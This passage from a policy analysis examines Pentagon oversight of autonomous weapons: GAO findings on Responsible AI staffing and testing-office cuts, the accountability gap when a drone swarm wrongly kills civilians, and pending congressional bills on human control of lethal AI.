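A 2022 plan turned the tenets into 64 tasks, such as developing tools for project teams. The Pentagon had not finished 29 of them by April 2026. The plan's stated purpose was to speed up AI adoption by giving people reasons to trust the technology, so the unfinished work is a failure even by the standards of officials who mainly want to move quickly.

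### What officials said about ten projects

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon and asked each about one use of AI, rather than picking ten projects at random from everything the department is building. Five were military services, three were agencies that deal with intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, and the others were Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents, but not all were weapons.

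Officials answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026):

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified risks of using the system in operations? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Did any of the project's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |
| Would anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |

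Finding risks is part of the officials' job, so the six who had identified some are not necessarily a cause for concern. The four who had found none might have had safe systems or might not have looked hard enough.

The answers about requirements are more troubling. Contractors build to requirements, and testers check against them. If nobody has written down how reliable a target recognizer must be, testers can measure its error rate but have no standard for failing it.

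An answer of "don't know" about monitoring does not rule it out, and Czyz said some of the projects were at an early stage. But deciding later is risky because the drone may need a recorder or data link that engineers have to include in the design.

All ten organizations had taken at least one step on governance for their project. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had done the same for oversight activities, so at least two had plans for a body but not yet for what it would do.

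GAO cautioned that the ten projects can't represent the whole department, according to EconoTimes, so the survey shows that these gaps exist but not how common they are. Officials had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. Even with a random sample, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

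The officials' answers also predate Hegseth's January 2026 strategy and the Pentagon's announcement that DAWG had taken over Replicator, although GAO updated its project summaries through March 2026. The answers contain very little information about DAWG's own weapons.

### Three people for ten posts

The staffing figures don't have the same sampling problem. A 2023 memo authorized ten Responsible AI posts in the Chief Digital and AI Office, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026, the office had filled three of them. That is one person for every 126 known uses of AI, though this ratio overstates the workload because the services are supposed to run their own programs. But six of the ten organizations said that sharing resources and best practices would help them apply the tenets, according to Military Times.

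The council where organizations were supposed to share their practices did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Bot Mutiny reports that Air Force officials, who were setting up their own oversight during the gap, had trouble getting information about other organizations' practices.

In August 2025 the Pentagon made the Chief Digital and AI Office report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the Deputy Secretary. Michael is therefore also responsible for the office with the empty posts, which its officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill during the restructuring.

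GAO recommended that the office define the council's responsibilities and how often it meets, and that it address its shortage of Responsible AI staff. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on similar AI problems. The Pentagon agreed with both new recommendations by email, though agreeing to address the shortage does not commit it to hiring seven people. It had not implemented either recommendation by 22 October and did not answer when NPR asked for a date.

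### Cuts to the independent testing office

Hegseth ordered the cuts to the testing office on 27 May 2025. Its authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 within weeks and had recovered to 45 by January 2026. GAO gives a breakdown that shows where the losses fell:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
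| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Not included in the breakdown | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 126 | 30 | 45 |

Two-thirds of the restored posts went to space and cyber. The air, naval and land teams, which would presumably oversee most drones, had 19 posts between them in January, down from 48 before the cuts. These figures leave out military staff, so the office has more people than the table shows.

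Hegseth also abolished the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Judging by its name, the directorate was a natural place to develop methods for testing AI.

The office lost influence as well as people. Its senior civilian deputies had ranked roughly with two-star generals, and Hegseth replaced them with lower-ranking staff who also had to keep their old jobs. An August letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites GAO's finding that the senior posts had put the office on "more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programs. A general may find it easier to ignore a lower-ranking official's objections to a test plan.

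Hegseth's reasons were money and speed. He told the office to cut functions that were redundant or not required by law, and projected savings of $300 million a year. He said the changes would also improve the military's "lethality, readiness, and efficiency". Some work probably was duplicated, since the services have their own testers, and GAO accepted that the changes had streamlined some processes.

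In November 2025 he defended his acquisition reforms more generally, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". That makes sense as a reason to risk money on drones that may fail their trials, but it is a weaker reason to cut testing, because a fault that testers miss before fielding becomes an operational risk for the troops who use the weapon.

The office had 173 programs on its oversight list in fiscal 2025, down from 265 the year before. Some of the removed programs had finished testing, the Pentagon had canceled or merged others, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. The number of programs per civilian post still rose from about two to nearly four. Staff told GAO they were covering weapons outside their expertise and mentioned gaps in electronic warfare, which matters for drones because jamming is one of the main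 dangers they face.

GAO did not confirm any case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. But it warned of "undocumented shortfalls", which would be hard to find, so the lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring.

### More weapons and fewer people to check them

The "middle tier of acquisition" is a fast track that fields weapons sooner by skipping some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the testing office was overseeing 15 of about 110 programs on this track, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that work. Service test teams may still have tested the other 95 or so. But the office's staff told GAO they were concerned the services could use the fast track to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

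This gap matters for DAWG because Hegseth's drone portfolio leaves out major acquisition programs. The testing office oversees all major programs, according to CBS News, but no law explicitly requires it to oversee fast-track programs. Independent oversight could therefore be optional for most of the new drones, unless the testing office adds them to its list.

DAWG's planned growth would add to the testers' work mainly through new designs and software versions. If DAWG fielded 20 new types and updated each one monthly, it would produce 240 versions a year, or about 13 for each of the 19 posts in the air, naval and land teams, in addition to the weapons they already cover.

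Even if cutting the testers saved the full $300 million that Hegseth expected, the saving would equal about half of one percent of the $54.6 billion the Pentagon requested for the weapons. Ernst's complaint that the "policy architecture" was lagging is stronger for testing than for the directive's definitions, because the Pentagon was reducing its ability to check weapons while asking to buy far more of them.

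### Can soldiers and wars do the testing?

Defenders of the faster approach can reply that troops also test weapons by using them. Michael said that using LUCAS in the Middle East had sped up its development, and about 100 service members tried companies' drones at Fort Benning. Soldiers notice things that engineers miss, such as a screen that is unreadable in sunlight. A real enemy also jams signals and hides in ways that a test range may not reproduce.

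In a December 2025 report, GAO found that leading companies test repeatedly during development, involve testers early and keep asking users for feedback, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. Pentagon policies for major and fast-track programs mostly did not reflect these practices. The department fully agreed with only seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, and the Navy rejected one that would have required test plans to formalize continuous user feedback. GAO called for earlier and better testing, which requires skilled testers throughout a project.

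Quick trials are good at showing whether a drone flies, survives jamming and hits its target, but much worse at showing whether it avoids hitting anything else. If the range has no ambulances or school buses, testers can't learn from even a perfect score what the drone would do near one. A short competition is also unlikely to include enough tests to show that the error rate is low.

Combat provides many more attacks, but the records are poor. Crews notice when a target survives, since they may have to attack it again, but a wrongly destroyed car may look like a success until someone visits the site. Software that works in the Iranian desert could also fail in a crowded Pacific port. A failed test in combat may harm civilians or American troops.

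The military could get some of the benefits without letting the software choose targets. A crew could send a drone at a radar station that a person had selected, while the targeting model recorded what it would have attacked along the way and transmitted those choices while the link lasted. Analysts could then compare the choices with other imagery, and the model's mistakes would not kill anyone. Jamming would block some of the data, and the analysts would make mistakes in checking the rest.

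## Who answers when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly

An autonomous weapon will sometimes kill the wrong people, however well the military tests it. Critics argue that this can leave an accountability gap, in which nobody can fairly or lawfully be held responsible for the deaths. The legal outcome can differ from the fair one, because a court might convict a commander who did not deserve it or have no law under which to convict one who did.

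### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs soldiers who have put down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft has made no mistake about who they are. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges, so Sparrow asks whom to charge instead. His argument runs as follows:

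1. A side can fight justly only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths it causes, especially civilian deaths.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent, because a machine that learns from experience may make choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible, because orders influence such a machine but do not determine what it does.
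4. The machine is not responsible, because punishment has to make the guilty party suffer, and a machine cannot suffer in a way that matters morally.
5. That leaves nobody, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow thinks responsibility matters partly out of respect for the dead. He writes that if nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, their killers have treated them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who did it and why. Responsibility also matters for a practical reason: the laws of war would deter very little if prosecutors had nobody to charge. He accepts that every war has accidents, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible.

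Several philosophers have tried to show that the commander is responsible. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) points out that the commander chose to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors, which meets the usual conditions for blame, control and foresight. This is a good reason to blame a commander for launching a weapon known to be unreliable, but a weaker reason to blame one for a particular death, since any weapon can foreseeably go wrong and few people would call an artillery officer a criminal over one stray shell.

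Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. Families would then know who was responsible, and an official who had accepted that responsibility might read the test results more carefully. But criminal courts punish people for their own actions, so accepting responsibility in advance could probably justify a resignation or demotion but not prison.

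Other replies concern the machine itself. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the claim that there would be no appropriate subject for punishment. Even if that is right about future robots, punishing the machine would do little for the victims of a one-way attack drone, because the drone destroys itself in the attack.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's whole argument and finds nothing wrong with autonomous weapons in principle. Sparrow's machine is certainly odd, because its decisions must be independent enough to excuse the commander but not enough to make the machine guilty. He compares it to child soldiers, who make real choices in battle but are too young to bear full responsibility for them. The comparison only partly helps him, because an adult who sends children to fight is gravely to blame for sending them. Sparrow could reply that nobody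 should send machines either, for the same reason.

Who is responsible depends largely on how autonomous the weapon is. Sparrow's aircraft has something like desires and beliefs, and revises them as it learns. A drone that searches a valley for armored vehicles is autonomous by the Pentagon's definition but has nothing like desires or beliefs. Sparrow wrote that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to long-range artillery, whose users accept the risk of a miss when they fire. Most of the drones DAWG wants are probably still comparable to artillery. AI agents that plan their own steps, which the Pentagon is bringing into targeting, are closer to Sparrow's aircraft.

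### A swarm hits a bus

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, argues that existing law would let almost everyone involved escape liability. This legal argument does not depend on the machine having desires. A hypothetical case shows where the law would let people escape liability and where it would not.

In a hypothetical case, a commander sends a swarm of 40 drones to destroy armored vehicles in a 10-kilometer square. According to an intelligence report, civilians have left the area. Jamming cuts the operator's link after ten minutes. Soon after, two drones misidentify a bus as a troop carrier and destroy it, killing 23 civilians. The driver covered the windows with metal sheets to stop shrapnel, and the company that trained the targeting model never tested it on a bus like that. Senior officials approved the weapon at both stages, and nobody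 broke a rule.

The law of war requires attackers to aim at military targets and take feasible precautions to protect civilians, but it does not make every mistake a crime. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, and nobody in this case intended to kill civilians.

A human crew might also escape criminal punishment. After an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing 42 people, the military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges. A pilot who honestly mistook the bus for a troop carrier would probably not go to prison either. This part of the gap already exists, but autonomous weapons could widen it because investigators can question a pilot, but not a drone, to find out whether the mistake was honest or reckless.

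### The operator and the commander

Under international criminal law, the operator would be directly responsible only for launching the swarm intending to commit a crime, according to Human Rights Watch. American military law also covers negligence. Under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, negligent dereliction of duty is an offense, and killing someone through culpable negligence can be manslaughter. An operator who typed in the wrong search area or ignored a warning could face a court-martial. This operator did neither, and could not have stopped the attack after losing the link. The families could not realistically sue, since government employees are mostly immune from civil suits.

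The operator may also be blamed too much. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which is about people who work with drone swarms, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest the machine who absorbs the blame for a much larger system. If the link had held and the operator had been given three seconds to veto the strike, the record would show that a person had let it go ahead. But Just Security warns that operators tend to defer to automated systems and may not be able to tell when the output is unreliable. Punishing the operator would give the families a culprit but would not change the targeting model.

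The commander seems a better candidate because of command responsibility, the doctrine that makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Human Rights Watch finds four obstacles to applying it to an autonomous weapon:

- **No underlying crime:** the subordinate has to have committed a crime, and a drone cannot form the intent that a crime requires.
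- **Knowledge:** the commander must have known, or had reason to know, that the crime was coming.
- **Prevention or punishment:** nobody can punish a drone, and it may attack too quickly for anyone to stop it.
- **Effective control:** the commander must have been able to control the subordinate in practice, and jamming had ended that.

Knowing that drones sometimes make mistakes would not be enough to make a commander criminally liable. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) cites the appeal of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, before the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges rejected a negligence standard and required that the commander have had information that put him on notice of offenses. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court also covers military commanders who "should have known", but the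 United States has not joined that court.

It makes more sense to treat the drone as a weapon, and ask whether the commander used it with proper care, than to treat it as a bad soldier, as the preceding analysis does. Human Rights Watch considers this approach and concludes that the commander would probably still not have foreseen the deaths. That is right in the bus case, because the commander had an approved weapon and an intelligence report, and no reason to doubt either.

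Slightly different facts would change the answer. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, cites 2024 Bloomberg reporting that Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good conditions and 30 percent in snow. A commander who had seen such figures and still launched a swarm in a snowstorm, near a road that civilians used, could hardly call the result unforeseeable, and a military court might well find culpable negligence.

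The first mistaken strike on a bus would also give commanders warning that another could follow. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's error would count as a warning about that robot only, or about every robot with the same programming. If drones run identical software, it makes sense to treat the error as a warning about all of them. Commanders might then be easier to hold responsible for drones' errors than for soldiers' crimes, because one soldier's crime reveals little about what the others will do. But commanders would get the warning only if someone found out that the burned vehicle was a bus and told the other units.

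### The company that trained the model

A criminal case against the company would fail without evidence that it meant to cause unlawful deaths. A civil suit is more promising than it was in 2015, when Human Rights Watch described American military contractors as largely immune. The Supreme Court has since narrowed their protection.

The older defense comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a Marine pilot who drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outward, as the government had specified. A supplier is not liable under state law for a faulty design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers. Lower courts later went well beyond this and blocked most combat-related suits against contractors.

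On 22 April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the idea that a contractor shares the government's protection just because the harm happened in a war zone. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, a Taliban operative working under the contractor Fluor had set off a suicide bomb at an American base in Afghanistan, and a wounded soldier sued the company for failing to supervise the bomber. The justices voted six to three to let the suit proceed. A contractor has a defense when it did what the government ordered or authorized, but the Army had found that Fluor broke its instructions.

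In the bus case, a lot would depend on the contract. If the Pentagon asked for a model that recognizes armored vehicles and left the training images to the company, the company could not easily say that the government chose the flaw. *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, a legal commentary, adds that AI specifications tend to describe what a system should do instead of how to build it, and that whether a system meets them is a matter of probability. Both points make the *Boyle* defense harder to use. But the defense would be strong if the company had reported trouble with covered windows and the Pentagon had approved that exact model anyway.

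Even if the families got past immunity, they would need expert witnesses and evidence that the government might withhold as a state secret. They would also have to prove a defect, and Human Rights Watch notes that courts developed this area of law for physical faults, such as failed brakes, rather than for software. The company would blame the commander for launching near a road, a decision that belongs to the military. Justice Samuel Alito warned in his dissent that such trials would have juries second-guessing wartime decisions.

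Congress could restore the broader immunity by statute or narrow it further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). Meanwhile, Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reports that contractors are likely to reconsider their prices. The Pentagon may therefore pay for some of the risk, which would not be a bad result if it made careful companies cheaper to hire than careless ones.

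### The officials who approved it and the United States

The officials who signed the approvals probably knew more about the weapon's error rates than anyone in the battalion, but they are the least likely to face a court. The law of war requires a legal review of a new weapon, and an official who approves one after an honest review has not committed a war crime if it later fails. Courts-martial do not normally try civilians such as the under secretaries, although the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs is an officer. The government's immunity for policy decisions can block civil suits over the choice of a weapon.

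Their accountability is therefore mostly political. The President can fire them and Congress can question them. The "blank check" would be most useful here, because the directive already has each official sign at each stage. Requiring the signers to publicly explain any wrongful strike would add little burden.

The United States itself is the easiest party to hold responsible. Under international law, a country is responsible for what its armed forces do, and Malik and colleagues point out that this is true no matter who or what carried out the attack. If the strike broke the law of war, the country whose citizens died could demand reparations.

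The families could do little on their own. Federal law lets people sue the government for some wrongs, but not over policy choices, wartime combat or events in foreign countries, and the bus case involves all three. Human Rights Watch cites Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. American courts dismissed the relatives' suits. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, but only after Iran had sued it at the International Court of Justice.

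A no-fault fund would be quicker, since the families would have to prove only that an American autonomous weapon had harmed them. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would create one, and objects that compensation neither condemns nor deters anyone. Both objections are fair, but neither justifies leaving the families with nothing. Paying them from the drone program's own budget might also have a small deterrent effect.

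### Does the commander stay responsible?

The Pentagon holds that people remain responsible for what its weapons do. Directive 3000.09 requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The department's AI principles likewise keep its personnel responsible for how they develop and use AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including the United States, have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines and that weapons must operate under a responsible human chain of command.

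But "responsible" can mean several things. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* separates four kinds of responsibility, and the commander in the bus case does not have all of them:

| Kind of responsibility | In the bus case |
|---|---|
| Culpability: someone deserves blame | Probably nobody, if everyone took proper care |
| Moral accountability: someone can explain the decision | The commander can explain the launch, but perhaps nobody can explain why the model chose the bus |
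| Public accountability: citizens get an explanation from their institutions | Only if the Pentagon investigates and publishes what it finds |
| Active responsibility: someone is able and motivated to prevent the harm | The commander before the launch, and nobody after the link failed |

The Pentagon is right that a commander always has duties. Before the launch, the commander has to choose the area, check for civilians and decide whether the weapon suits the job. A commander who neglects any of these can be blamed, whatever software the weapon uses. But in the bus case, the commander did what the duty required and 23 people still died. The official position makes the commander responsible, but it doesn't identify anyone to punish when the commander hasn't failed in a duty.

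It may be right that no one is convicted for some of these deaths. Convicting a careful commander just so that someone is held responsible would be unjust, as Sparrow recognized. The department would be more convincing if it admitted that some deaths will have no culprit and said who must investigate them, who pays the families and who must correct the software.

### What critics say about the 2026 spending push

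The Brennan Center published Toh and Ayoub's general report on military AI spending in March, two months before the hearing. Their most specific complaint is that Directive 3000.09 does not establish who will be held accountable, or how, when an autonomous weapon causes unlawful harm. They want guidance on dividing responsibility between operators, commanders and developers. The directive does impose duties, but it would not help anyone divide the blame for a wrongful killing.

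They also write that the Pentagon's framework for investigating civilian harm does not address the role of AI. Investigators could find that the intelligence report was wrong about the road and close the case without examining the targeting model. This is probably the most useful criticism, because the department could act on it without settling any philosophical questions.

*$54 Billion for Killer Robots?*, by the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, attacks DAWG's request. It argues that limiting human involvement distances people from the use of force and makes it harder to hold an administration to account for its military decisions. It adds that several years of funding through reconciliation would make the program harder for Congress to end. The funding argument is sound, but the paper exaggerates in calling the weapons "nearly ungoverned", because testing rules and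 senior reviews already apply.

A joint civil-society statement published by Amnesty International USA demands criminal responsibility for those who choose to deploy AI systems that are used in international crimes. It also rejects the idea that a "human in the loop" or limits built into the models can currently make such systems safe. Existing law is enough to prosecute a commander who deploys a system to commit a crime. The demand is harder to meet when a system causes deaths that nobody intended, because there may be no international crime.

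Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, sent the Armed Services Committees a letter in June arguing that federal law does not clearly stop AI weapons from killing a person without real human control. The signers included a former Army general counsel and a former Pentagon AI policy director, according to the group's announcement. A statute requiring human control over each attack on people would affect blame as well as safety. An official who removed that control would have broken the law, and investigators would not have to prove that anyone intended the deaths.

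Allison McManus's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published by the Center for American Progress in October, argues more broadly that the 2027 NDAA should ensure that the department protects safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops military AI. She focuses on making the department meet its obligations in the first place, which would leave fewer deaths to assign blame for.

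Faith leaders have made two different objections. On 17 April, a cross-faith group appealed to the committees' leaders on the basis of the sanctity of human life, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation. According to Rocco, in *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons*, the signers warned that AI in war was outpacing the legal and moral frameworks meant to govern it, and asked for enforceable standards of human control. Ernst said something very similar a month later.

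The other objection is to the spending itself. *Faith Communities Urge Congress Reject $1.5 Trillion Pentagon Budget* (2026), an interfaith letter published by the Quaker lobbying group FCNL, asks Congress to spend the money on human needs instead. Its signers could object to the budget even if people chose every drone's targets.

Pope Leo's objection is closer to Sparrow's. He wrote that people must keep responsible control over decisions to kill and not hand them to "opaque or automated processes", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). He and Pope Francis have argued that handing such decisions to algorithms insulates politicians and military leaders from the moral weight of what they do. This could be true even where the law works perfectly, because a commander can be legally answerable for the bus and still feel that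 the machine did it.

### Who approved the weapon, and who gets to know

Some of the criticism is really about secrecy. The Pentagon could know exactly who approved the swarm, who launched it and which version of the software chose the bus, without telling anyone outside. Malik and colleagues, who write mainly about cyber weapons, point out that a government can keep every record needed to establish legal responsibility without showing any of them to its legislature or the public.

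Toh and Ayoub call the problem a "triple black box". National security decisions are already secret, AI makes them harder to explain, and the companies' proprietary software and obscure contracts add another layer of secrecy. They accept that some information is too sensitive to release, but they want the military to disclose basic details about how it uses AI, whether it has adequately tested the systems, and what contractors do. It could, for example, publish unclassified summaries of its AI inventories.

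Supporters can fairly answer that an enemy would also read those summaries, and that the defense committees already receive reports on approvals and waivers. Committee members can ask questions in closed session that would be reckless to ask in public. But waiver notices can arrive up to 30 days after the waiver is issued. For autonomous cyber weapons, Malik and colleagues propose notifying a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorization and letting it question the reviewers. They think oral questioning matters because a written summary is easy to fake. The same deadline could work for authorizing a new type of drone, though probably not for every launch.

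More disclosure would let Congress find out whether the approval had been careless, though it would not make anyone culpable for what happened to the bus. The officials who signed the approval are unlikely to be held accountable any other way.

### Would machine records help?

Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that machines could make responsibility easier to trace. A drone can record its camera footage, how it classified each vehicle, which software it was running and what orders it had received. A frightened soldier may remember a strike wrongly or lie about it. With good logs, investigators could learn within hours that the model had misclassified the metal sheets as armor, and the company could test for that error before the next launch.

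This argument is strong but incomplete. It answers part of Sparrow's complaint, because the relatives would get a better account of what happened than many families get in wars fought without autonomous weapons. But somebody has to build the recorder and keep the data, which is hardest with one-way drones. A log can also record that the model labeled the bus a troop carrier but not why.

The military's record with simpler systems is discouraging. Hoodline's *Capitol Clash Over Pentagon's $54.6 Billion Drone Swarm Gamble* (2026) summarizes an investigation by The Independent and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, into a strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a civilian. American officials had at times said the strike used AI-assisted targeting, but Central Command later told the investigators it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had been used.

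Supporters also argue that autonomous weapons might kill fewer civilians than people do. If that proved true by a wide margin, the accountability gap alone would be a poor reason to reject them, because most people would rather survive a war than have someone to blame for their death. Human Rights Watch thinks it unlikely that machines will ever match human judgment in these decisions. Settling the disagreement requires counting wrongful deaths, which takes the same records as holding someone accountable for them.

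## What Congress has proposed to put into law

A statute would bind Hegseth and later defense secretaries, who can otherwise rewrite Directive 3000.09 on their own authority. Congress can also set reporting deadlines by law and withhold money until the Pentagon meets them. The Senate committee's 2027 NDAA, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), already does this on smaller matters. One section would limit funds until the Pentagon provides information on the small-drone industry, and two others would limit travel money for Michael's post.

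The stand-alone bills on autonomous weapons rely on certifications, reports to committees and, in several cases, a ban on fielding weapons without the required approval. None makes funding conditional on compliance or sets a penalty for officials who break its rules.

### Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act

Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 17 March, two months before she argued at the hearing that Congress should set the limits. The bill would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch a nuclear weapon, to monitor or target people in the United States without an individualized legal basis, or to apply lethal force with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The last two prohibitions are close to the limits Anthropic refused to drop.

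Senator Slotkin's office says the bill ensures that humans authorize when and how these weapons fire, but the text is looser than that. The bill takes the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from the directive, which lets a commander authorize a whole search instead of each strike. It adds "supervision", which might mean that someone has to be able to watch the weapon, but it doesn't define either term.

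Other parts are stricter than current policy. All other uses of AI in autonomous weapons would have to follow the directive "dated January 25, 2023", so Hegseth could not loosen those rules by issuing a new version. But even a sensible correction would need an act of Congress if it conflicted with the 2023 text.

A waiver would also be harder to get than under the directive. The Secretary, rather than his deputy, would have to sign it personally and notify Congress within five days, and it could last up to a year at a time. He would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver and that the weapon was no more likely than trained human operators, under equivalent conditions, to do something its commander did not intend.

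The human comparison is a good test, but the Pentagon would first have to document how often its operators make mistakes. The comparison also doesn't account for how many more strikes the military might carry out with drones.

### Gillibrand's ban

On 2 June, Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed the strictest bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would bar the Pentagon from developing, buying, fielding or using an autonomous weapon unless an exception applied. The exceptions resemble the directive's exemptions from senior review, including the one for supervised defenses of crewed ships and bases, but omit its loosest one, for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

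For any other autonomous weapon, the Secretary would have to ask Congress for permission and explain why a semi-autonomous weapon could not do the job. The Pentagon could field the weapon only after Congress enacted a joint resolution naming it and its mission, and permission would expire after three years. The bill limits the resolution to 20 days in committee and 10 hours of Senate debate, but this fast track is incomplete because only the Senate gets a special motion to bring the resolution to the floor.

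Gillibrand's proposal would also require an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to approve AI software that recommends targets for lethal operations, after realistic testing and a legal review. The Pentagon would have to keep logs, monitor the software after deployment and name the people accountable for it. The armed services committees would normally get 15 days' notice before the first deployment of each category of this software.

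One part of the bill seems broader than she intended. Semi-autonomous weapons are on the list of exceptions, and 30 days before fielding any excepted weapon, the Secretary must certify to Congress that it meets a long list of conditions. Since the bill's definition of "semi-autonomous" includes ordinary fire-and-forget missiles, the committees could receive many certifications for uncontroversial weapons.

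Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that no other senator had joined the bill and that Gillibrand planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the NDAA.

### Schiff's HALO Act

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or HALO Act, on 8 June. It would write into law the directive's two rounds of senior review, with three officials at each and no emergency waiver. It would also restore a safeguard, dropped by the Pentagon in 2023, that barred armed drones that lost communications from selecting and attacking targets no operator had chosen.

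A "designated commander" would be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements and would exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force. Schiff defines the commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Read literally, that definition could mean a four-star general thousands of miles away who is unaware of the mission. A battalion commander would be a more useful choice because that officer could check the search area.

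The HALO Act has the toughest enforcement of the six bills on paper. It would take effect 180 days after enactment, and the Pentagon would then have 180 days to review the weapons it already uses. If the Secretary could not attest that a weapon complied, he would have to "immediately cease all use" of it. But the same sentence requires a plan that includes any justification for "continued use of the system pending remediation". A secretary who wanted to keep using a weapon would rely on the second phrase, so Schiff would need to fix the wording.

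### Kelly's amendment and the Senate committee's NDAA

Kelly's stand-alone bill is the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). "Ultimate human responsibility" means that a commander or operator can understand the setting in which a weapon operates, can "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" its use of force, and can keep that use of force within the law. The requirements for supervision, intervention and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design". This is a large loophole, because a company could design a drone to fly without a radio link and then argue that its design made intervention inappropriate.

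His testing rules are better. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to certify any weapon that could select and attack targets without human supervision before the Pentagon fielded it. An independent team would first try to jam, spoof and manipulate the weapon, and testers would have to repeat their work after any significant software update. This would give the decision to an official who isn't responsible for delivering drones, but Hegseth has cut that official's civilian staff by nearly two-thirds.

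The Senate Armed Services Committee put substantial parts of Kelly's bill into its NDAA, according to the Arms Control Association. Under Kelly's amendment, Hegseth could still issue a new directive, but it could not require less than the statute. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, therefore overstate the amendment's effect when they write that it would effectively override Trump's order to update the directive. Kelly voted against the NDAA, citing its cost and Trump's decision to go to war with Iran in defiance of Congress.

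Most of the committee's language on autonomous weapons follows another bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), by Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed. That bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" and AI as far as practicable, under continuous human oversight. Review would begin before prototyping, earlier than under the directive, and would cover more of DAWG's work. Each approval would last three years, during which a drone with weekly software updates would go through about 150 versions.

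Coons and Reed also propose two risk levels, much as Michael suggested at the hearing. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life if it fails, and a Level 2 weapon poses moderate to high risk. Almost any armed drone would be Level 2, and weapons at both levels would go through the same review, so the labels would change very little.

A more worrying change is that Coons and Reed would replace the directive's three signatures with a decision by the under secretary for research and engineering, currently Michael. He would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding a weapon, and the under secretary for policy would have no formal say. The committee's version may have fixed this, because the Arms Control Association describes it as codifying the directive's existing review.

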